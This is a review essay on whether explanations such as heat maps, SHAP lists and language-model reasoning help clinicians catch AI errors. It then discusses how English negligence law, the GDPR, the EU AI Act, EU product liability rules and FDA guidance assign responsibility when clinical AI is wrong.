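Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

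The experienced radiologists knew how to read a mammogram but still got more than half of these wrong. The experiment didn't test whether an explanation would have helped them catch the wrong outputs.

### Heat maps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong output. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen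 at random, also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
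| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have undone more than half of the harm or added to it. Clinicians who saw the heat maps still did much worse than they had with no AI.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians know that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but to catch the error they would also have to infer that a highlighted bone meant the model was responding to the patient's age. Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has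 to understand what the explanation is communicating".

### More right answers, but no more errors caught

Heat maps did better in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Every radiologist saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of diseased and healthy images that a reader gets right, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map added, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

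With heat maps, the radiologists followed correct outputs more often (82.1%, against 72.4% without them) but overruled wrong outputs slightly less often (50.8% against 57.7%). These results don't support Hatherley and colleagues, who cite this experiment as evidence that heat maps help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Their claim does fit the study's other experiment, in which 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs, and those without overruled 86.4%.

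Accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors, because most outputs are correct. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let R be the change in how often clinicians answer correctly when the AI is right, and W the change when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then changes by

(1 − e)R + eW

The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on 5 of the 50 X-rays, so e is 0.1. With R at +9.7 points and W at −6.9, the result is

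0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8.0 points

This is the change in ordinary accuracy, which counts every X-ray equally, so it is larger than the change in balanced accuracy. With the same R and W, the heat maps would stop being worthwhile only if the AI were wrong more than 58% of the time.

A hospital that wants fewer mistakes overall should welcome such heat maps. But to blame a radiologist for following a wrong output, an inquiry must establish whether she could have recognised the error, and the gain in accuracy doesn't show that. The experiment also doesn't show that heat maps make radiologists worse at catching errors, since that comparison used only five X-rays.

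### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

A heat map shows only where to look, so an explanation might work better if it gave a specialist's reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that names the features dermatologists already use to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. The explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but dermatologists weren't significantly more accurate with them than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

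In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had more success with an improved system that showed only its highest-confidence explanation. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, though 20 did worse with explanations and 22 did the same.

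The dermatologists all saw the version without explanations first, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the images twice. The researchers consider this unlikely because studies show that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Some of the gain may also have come from agreeing with the AI slightly more often (in 658 of 753 cases, up from 644), since the AI was more accurate on its own test images than the dermatologists were in the study.

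### Reasons from a language model

A language model can explain its output in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to check than a highlighted patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

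| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

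The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with a list of five possible diagnoses, but they followed them just as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. These rates come from only a few cases in each group, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

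The reasoning group was still 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This may be partly because GPT-4 gave slightly better advice when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that allowed for this still favoured the reasoning format. However, the advantage wasn't significant in the subset of cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong.

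The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a language-model assistant with thirteen family doctors in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had conditions that are hard to diagnose. In about half of the consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval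 2.7 to 22.6). The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and no group saw suggestions without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions. Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the assistant's suggestions, so agreement with a wrong output doesn't prove that the output caused the error.

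### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers often measure how much clinicians trust an AI system or how often they agree with it, but neither measure shows whether the clinicians' decisions improved. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare those decisions with. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with those suggestions and a list of the factors behind them.

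The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and by 85 ml when it came with an explanation. Both shifts were statistically significant, while the 70 ml shift with other doctors' doses was not. The explanation therefore added no measurable influence. The doctors could not judge its influence themselves, since their ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that wants to know whether a new explanation screen helps its staff will therefore need a test other than a survey of their opinions.

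In another intensive care study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 simulated cases after seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestions had a large influence, but a changed prescription can be a correction or a new mistake.

Trust can depend on things that have little to do with a system's accuracy. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 80 clinicians, developers, adolescent patients and caregivers about tools that infer mental states from sensor data. A dominant factor in their trust was whether a tool's outputs matched what they already believed. The doctor on the surgical ward told the language model that she suspected sepsis, and she may have trusted its note more because it agreed with her.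 Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

### Why do the results differ?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance compared with unexplained AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but in two others they lowered trust when the advice was wrong.

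One likely reason for the differences is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A worker can see whether a part that a heat map marks as missing from a circuit board is really missing, but a radiologist whose heat map marks a faint shadow on a lung still has to make the same difficult judgement as before. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations can also prompt people to check their own thinking. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, which tested members of the public on radiology reports, explanations reduced errors even when the AI's recommendation was wrong. This is the best evidence here that explanations can help people catch errors, though the participants weren't clinicians.

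Expertise sometimes helps. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. In another study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. But in the later melanoma study, more experienced dermatologists gained no more from explanations than less experienced ones.

Few studies have examined time pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe one in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked without AI, but relying on an AI made them as accurate as colleagues without a limit. If the AI had been wrong, the same reliance would presumably have reduced their accuracy.

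How often the AI errs also matters. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so participants had no errors to catch. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, half of the AI's predictions came from the biased model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI, which could explain why heat maps added only 1.5 points to their accuracy with the standard model. In a hospital where the model fails once in a hundred cases, staff may stop looking for errors before one occurs.

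Studies also differ in what they compare explained AI with. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 76 of 87 comparisons favoured people working with AI over people working alone. Such comparisons can't show that explanations were responsible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively, and the last increase wasn't statistically significant. Nearly all of the six-point gain came from the prediction, but a supplier could truthfully advertise it as a gain from "explainable AI".

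The resources available to clinicians in the no-AI condition also matter. The family doctors in the Spanish study had no reference material when they worked alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians without the language model could use conventional resources, and access to the model brought no significant improvement.

### When is it fair to blame the clinician?

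Even when shown an explanation, the radiologists in these experiments followed wrong outputs about 30% to 80% of the time, depending on the task and the type of explanation. When so many trained people make the same mistake under the same conditions, an inquiry shouldn't infer from the mistake alone that a particular doctor was careless.

The fact that a mistake is common doesn't fully excuse it, because a whole profession can become careless. Participants in an experiment may also try less hard than they would with a real patient, and only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. A doctor on a ward can go back and examine the patient, which most participants couldn't do, but she also has more interruptions and may be seeing the hundredth alert of the week.

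An inquiry should be especially wary of the argument that a doctor ought to have known better because the screen showed her the model's reasons. Yoon and colleagues argue that a doctor who understands a model's fault is more accountable for the harm, but this applies only if she did understand it. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had heat maps that pointed to the fault, and most of the harm remained. A plausible explanation of a wrong output can reasonably count in the doctor's favour, because it gave her less reason to doubt the advice. This is even more true if the explanation misdescribed what the model had computed, which she could not check.

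It is fairer to judge the doctor on checks that didn't depend on seeing through the explanation. The note left out the patient's fall in haemoglobin, but the result was in her record. If the doctor ordered antibiotics without examining the patient or looking at her blood results, the hospital can fairly hold that against the doctor, however convincing the note was. If the doctor did both, considered bleeding and still judged sepsis more likely, she may have made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. The inquiry should also ask whether she would have made the same decision without the software, as the Spanish doctors often did.

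A hospital could make that easier to establish by asking doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. But this might make them perform worse. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

The hospital also has to answer for relying on clinicians to catch errors. Before it introduces a system, it can give staff realistic cases that include some wrong outputs, have them work at their normal speed, and count how many errors they catch with and without the explanation. If they catch only half, as radiologists using heat maps did in Senoner and colleagues' study, the hospital knows that clinicians will miss the other half, and it can't then treat each missed error as the personal failure of whoever was on duty.

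## What explanation do courts and regulators ask for?

Suppose the woman on the surgical ward recovers from the allergic reaction and sues. What the doctor, hospital and developer would have to explain depends on whom she sues and in which country. English negligence law concentrates on the doctor's conduct, while EU law adds some rights to information about the software. In the United States, the quality of a product's explanations can affect whether a regulator reviews it at all.

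### Negligence in an English court

To win in England, the woman has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused her injury, each being more likely than not. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the two cases that define that standard of care.

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to take these precautions, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else.

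On its own, that test could protect a bad habit that many doctors share. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that the medical opinion must also have a logical basis. The case concerned a child who died after doctors did not put a breathing tube into his windpipe. The judges found the experts' reasons for not doing so defensible, so the defendant won again.

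In the woman's case, expert witnesses would say whether responsible doctors would have given antibiotics to a patient with her heart rate, blood results and recent operation. If the doctor examined her and wrote down why sepsis seemed more likely than bleeding, the court could judge that reasoning without hearing about decision trees. If the doctor instead argued that everyone at the hospital treats on the alert alone, the woman's lawyers could rely on *Bolitho*. If most alerts are false, as Tuttle and colleagues found for Epic's model, there is little logic in giving all flagged patients antibiotics without examining them.

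Judges also give weight to clinical guidelines, such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). A doctor who follows a guideline has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, and one who departs from it has to explain why. English law separately requires doctors to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz thinks this may include telling a patient that an AI system is known to work less well for people like her. If the risk is only a possibility because nobody has tested the system on such people, the doctor may not have to mention it.

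### When must a doctor follow the model?

Judges developed these tests before hospitals used machine learning, and lawyers disagree about how to apply them to it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require machines in some areas of diagnosis, once they were demonstrably better than doctors. Berz replies that a better average isn't enough, because a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. It may also improve results overall while doing worse for types of patients who were rare in its training data.

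Berz proposes two stages of transparency. Before a hospital adopts a tool, its users should be able to find out what the tool is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly. If they can, and if a regulator has approved the tool and a body such as NICE has endorsed it, a doctor would normally be expected to use it. She could justify not using it if, for example, the patient refused or fell outside the tool's intended scope, but not on the basis of a vague feeling of unease.

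The second stage concerns individual outputs. Berz argues that doctors can have a duty to follow a recommendation only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. They don't need to understand the whole algorithm.

The rules for a doctor who follows a wrong output are less strict about explanation. According to Berz, a doctor can normally reasonably rely on an endorsed tool within its scope, provided she also considers the rest of the evidence. If a mistake could be serious and the output has no discernible rationale, she may have to investigate further. But if an examination or laboratory test independently supports the output, she can reasonably rely on it however opaque the model is.

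### Are SHAP and heat maps a good enough bridge?

Berz relies on LIME, SHAP and saliency maps to provide a "bridge between statistical computation and clinical reasoning". Berz's sources for what these methods do are three posts on the website Towards Data Science. Berz also cites *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, but only to show that AI systems are opaque, and doesn't discuss its warning that post-hoc explanations can create a false sense of understanding.

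This is a weak basis for a legal duty. The two versions of SHAP ranked lactate and the antibiotic order differently for the same patient. Either ranking would give the doctor a reason she could understand, so either might satisfy Berz's second stage, but the two could lead her to treat the score quite differently.

Heat maps could also mislead a court. Berz suggests that a doctor may be liable if a map highlights an area inconsistent with the suspected diagnosis and she doesn't check the output by conventional means. Checking is sensible, but maps often miss the disease even when the network has classified the X-ray correctly, so a misplaced map is poor evidence that the doctor should have known the prediction was wrong. Her defence may be just as weak if it relies on a map that highlights the right area, because the network could have based its prediction on something else.

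One of Berz's examples shows that the missing information may be a probability rather than an explanation of the model. About 1% of women without symptoms who have a routine mammogram have breast cancer. Suppose the test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 9 in 98 chance of cancer, or about 9%. Doctors often guess 90%, a mistake that a calibrated probability would correct but a heat map wouldn't.

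Berz also describes what a useful screen might show beside a cancer risk of 0.72: the features behind the estimate, a range of uncertainty, and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data. Only identifying the features requires a post-hoc explanation. The developer can check the range and the warning against data, so a court could use them with more confidence. Berz's framework would be stronger if the second stage required information that can be checked this way and treated SHAP lists and heat maps as optional.

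### Judging the decision without explaining the model

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability*, share the critics' doubts about post-hoc explanations of individual predictions. They would instead apply the existing legal test of what a similarly situated doctor with similar resources would have done. Like London, they compare using an opaque model to prescribing a drug without knowing how it works, which is responsible if the doctor knows the evidence for it.

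They work through two cases. In the first, a model predicts that two patients are ready to leave hospital. One lives in the city centre, has private insurance and can easily come back. The other lives in a rural area, has too little insurance and tends not to seek care when he needs it. If the prediction is wrong, the second patient is in more danger, and a court could expect the doctor to have considered this. Even a perfect explanation of the prediction wouldn't include how far the patient lives from the hospital unless the model used that information.

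In the second case, a doctor types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to get ideas for a diagnosis. McCradden and Stedman compare accepting its answer as definite to adopting the diagnosis from a random search result. The doctor should ask whether her decision would be reasonable without ChatGPT, what other evidence supports it, and how the alternatives might harm the patient. These questions fit the language model's note on the surgical ward better than Berz's framework does, because Berz excludes generative systems.

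The two approaches often lead to the same verdict. The doctor has a defence under either if she examined the woman, read her blood results and recorded good reasons for suspecting sepsis. The approaches differ most when a doctor rejects a correct output. Berz would ask whether the system gave her an intelligible reason and why she didn't accept it, while McCradden and Stedman would ask whether her decision made sense given everything she knew, including how well the tool performs.

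McCradden and Stedman's approach fits the evidence about post-hoc methods better, but it helps less when the doctor had little information besides the output. Suppose a network detects early signs of disease that no radiologist can see. The radiologist using it can't confirm the output from the scan, so whether following it was reasonable depends almost entirely on how well others tested the network. McCradden and Stedman accept that the evidence for such tools varies and is beyond the individual doctor's control. A court would then have to look at the hospital that bought the network as well.

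### What if the records are gone?

Both papers advise doctors to document how they used an AI system's output. McCradden and Stedman want a clear record of the reasons for the decision. Berz wants the hospital to save the outputs and the steps staff took to accept, modify or reject them. Berz also explains what an English court might do if these records are missing.

A court can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they had been of the finest quality. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's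 evidence that noise had damaged his hearing.

Courts don't automatically draw an inference from missing records. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court declined to draw the inference the claimant wanted from a missing telephone log because nobody had a duty to keep the log. Berz therefore asks whether there was a duty to preserve the information and whether that duty was meant to protect people in the claimant's position. The burden of proof stays with the patient, but Berz argues that a party who uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it".

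An adverse inference works best for information the hospital could have kept. If the hospital threw away the inputs and the model version behind the score of 41, the daughter's expert can't rerun the model to see whether the colleague's antibiotic order mattered, and the court might reasonably assume that the result would have hurt the hospital's case. An adverse inference is harder to defend if the hospital just can't put several hundred decision trees into words, because that explanation never existed. Separately, a court could question the hospital's judgement in choosing such a model.

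Patients sometimes rely on another rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't normally happen without it. Berz thinks the rule will seldom help patients in AI cases, because validated systems produce false alarms even when everyone has been careful, and because the developer, the hospital and the doctor each control only part of what happens.

### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

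A hospital in Vienna is subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in a dispute about a mobile phone contract.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check her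 score.

The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough. The agency had to provide one however complex its system was. The court suggested that the agency might comply by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

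That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, such as "the sepsis score would have stayed below 30 without the antibiotic order". A printout of all the trees would be exact but would fail the court's intelligibility requirement. A SHAP list would be short enough, but it may not describe what was "actually applied", because models that work differently can produce the same list. The CJEU didn't consider any of these methods, so a national court would have to decide how much approximation to allow.

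The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian law generally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. If the right to an explanation applies, a developer in the EU therefore can't refuse to disclose information about its sepsis model just by calling the model proprietary.

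### Does it apply when a doctor decides?

The GDPR's right to information about automated decisions often won't apply to clinical AI. The GDPR's rules on these decisions cover those based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor examined the patient and weighed the AI's alert against her findings, she made the decision herself. The right to information is worded slightly more broadly, because it applies "at least" in those cases, but the CJEU's ruling concerned fully automated decisions.

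Having a person make the final decision doesn't always avoid the rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a hospital makes an automated decision when its doctors approve whatever the software recommends. The argument would be stronger if the hospital's logs showed that doctors approved every recommendation within seconds, and weaker for a sepsis alert that they regularly overrule. Software that ranks patients on a waiting list without human review would be a clearer case.

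Even when the right to an explanation doesn't apply, patients can ask for their personal data and check whether the data are correct. The CJEU treats a credit profile as data the person can obtain, so a risk score is probably covered too. The woman could then find out that her score was 41 and that the hospital had recorded her heart rate correctly, but not how the model combined her heart rate with the other inputs.

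### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. As Berz explains, a medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by an outside body under the EU's medical device rules, as most diagnostic software does. The table lists the parts of the Act that come closest to requiring an explanation.

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly | Does it cover medical devices? |
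|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer makes the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and supplies instructions that include its accuracy and known limits | Hospital | Yes |
| 14 | The design lets human overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | Clinical staff | Yes |
| 26 | The hospital monitors the system and keeps its automatic logs for at least six months | Hospital and investigators | Yes |
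| 86 | The user of the system explains its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Person affected | Not as such |

Article 13 doesn't require an interpretable model or name a method such as SHAP. The instructions must include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable", which leaves developers a lot of choice. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, but in the experiments with biased models and heat maps, people often missed errors even when the screen was meant to help. The six months of log retention in Article 26 is short for medical disputes. If the daughter complains after a year, the hospital may have deleted the logs unless another law or its own policy made it keep them longer.

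Article 86 would suit the daughter best, because it requires an account of the decision as well as the software. But the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, limits it to systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices become high-risk through Annex I instead, so a ward's sepsis model isn't covered just because it is a medical device. Annex III does include some health care systems, such as those used for emergency patient triage or for deciding who is eligible for public health services. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which AlgoSoc takes to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

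Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change. Article 86 doesn't state a start date, but it depends on the high-risk category, so patients probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

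The July regulation also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. Developers of medical devices may therefore have fewer separate duties than the table shows.

### Suing the developer

Negligence law requires the woman to show that somebody was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets her claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness if a defective product injured her. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an older sepsis model would generally fall under the previous rules.

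Under the directive, if the woman presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical evidence in a form that others can easily understand. Handing over the model's parameters might satisfy a disclosure order without meeting that requirement.

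The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer doesn't disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The woman shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- She shows that the harm resulted from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

Another presumption matters most for opaque models. It applies when a claimant has excessive difficulty proving her case even after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex. If she shows that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her harm, the court must presume whichever of the two she couldn't prove. Under the directive's introductory text, she doesn't have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics to establish this difficulty. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

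This approach changes who bears the risk when a model is opaque. The woman doesn't need a faithful explanation of the score, and the developer has a strong reason to keep good evidence about the model. But she still needs some sign of a defect, and a single false alarm from a model with a known false alarm rate wouldn't be enough. She would have a better case if the software had misread the units of her lactate result, or if the model performed far worse than stated in its instructions.

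The directive doesn't cover claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive with rules on evidence for fault-based claims about AI but withdrew it, so national law still mostly governs those claims.

### An explanation as a way out of regulation

A 2016 US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently interprets that law. The FDA issued it on 29 January, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. It is guidance, so it isn't legally binding.

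Software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

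For that last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software. It should cover the general method, the patients in the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also show the doctor relevant facts about her patient, including missing or unexpected values. Most of this is documentation and evidence of validation. The FDA adds that it helps if doctors can clearly understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it doesn't recommend any particular explanation method.

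It is unclear whether an opaque model could qualify. The FDA mentions machine learning as one method a developer might describe, and says the basis can be explained in plain language however complex the software is. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), which covers the first January version, criticizes the agency for not explaining how AI products could meet the criteria. The later version's recommendations don't settle this, because even complete documentation can't show why one patient scored 41.

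The sepsis alert doesn't qualify in any case, because the decision is urgent. The FDA thinks a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. For example, the agency doesn't intend to regulate software as a device if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but does intend to if the software predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) lists software that detects sepsis from real-time data among the products that remain regulated. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

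The language model's note would fail for the same reason, and probably also because it directed treatment by telling the doctor to "start antibiotics now". A tool that listed possible causes of a fast heart rate for a routine review the next morning would have a better chance of passing.

The FDA's position on urgent decisions is realistic, since a doctor making one can't stop to study how a model was built. The rule is awkward for less urgent software, because a developer can avoid the FDA's review by giving doctors enough information to do their own, and DocNotes warns that the quality of these explanations will vary. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, and the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether doctors can actually do it. Now that the health department has abolished its separate disclosure label, hospitals have even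 more reason to ask for those tests.

### Has a court decided a case about clinical AI?

Neither Berz nor McCradden and Stedman cite a judgment on whether a doctor was negligent to follow or reject a machine learning model, so their accounts of what judges will want are informed predictions. Berz reasons from cases about electroconvulsive therapy, noise on ships and a missing phone log. McCradden and Stedman expect courts to keep looking at the whole decision until there are rulings on particular tools.

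A related US lawsuit, against the insurer UnitedHealth, concerns payment for care rather than treatment. Patients' families alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off coverage for nursing care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. The insurer's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions, so the families could argue that using software instead broke that promise. To answer that claim, the insurer would have to show who made each decision, which it could do without explaining how the algorithm worked.

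## Can clinicians and hospitals be accountable without explaining the model?

Some writers think clinicians and hospitals can account for their decisions without explaining the model, by showing that it works, that they used it properly and that someone is responsible for the results. Others think this would still leave patients without reasons they have a right to hear.

### The argument from opacity

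Mishra found that people often say opaque models undermine accountability without explaining how, and reconstructed the argument for them:

1. Nobody can inspect the reasoning that leads a deep-learning model to its output.
2. People need to inspect that reasoning to apply the current standards for medical conduct.
3. If people can't apply those standards, accountability suffers.

The conclusion is that using such models damages accountability. Mishra illustrates the second premise with a doctor who looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan, such as abnormally dark areas or flattened grooves on the brain's surface. If a colleague disagrees with her, she can ask how the colleague interprets those signs, and an expert witness can later judge whether she weighed the answer sensibly. But if a neural network outputs a high probability of stroke, she has no such reasons to weigh.

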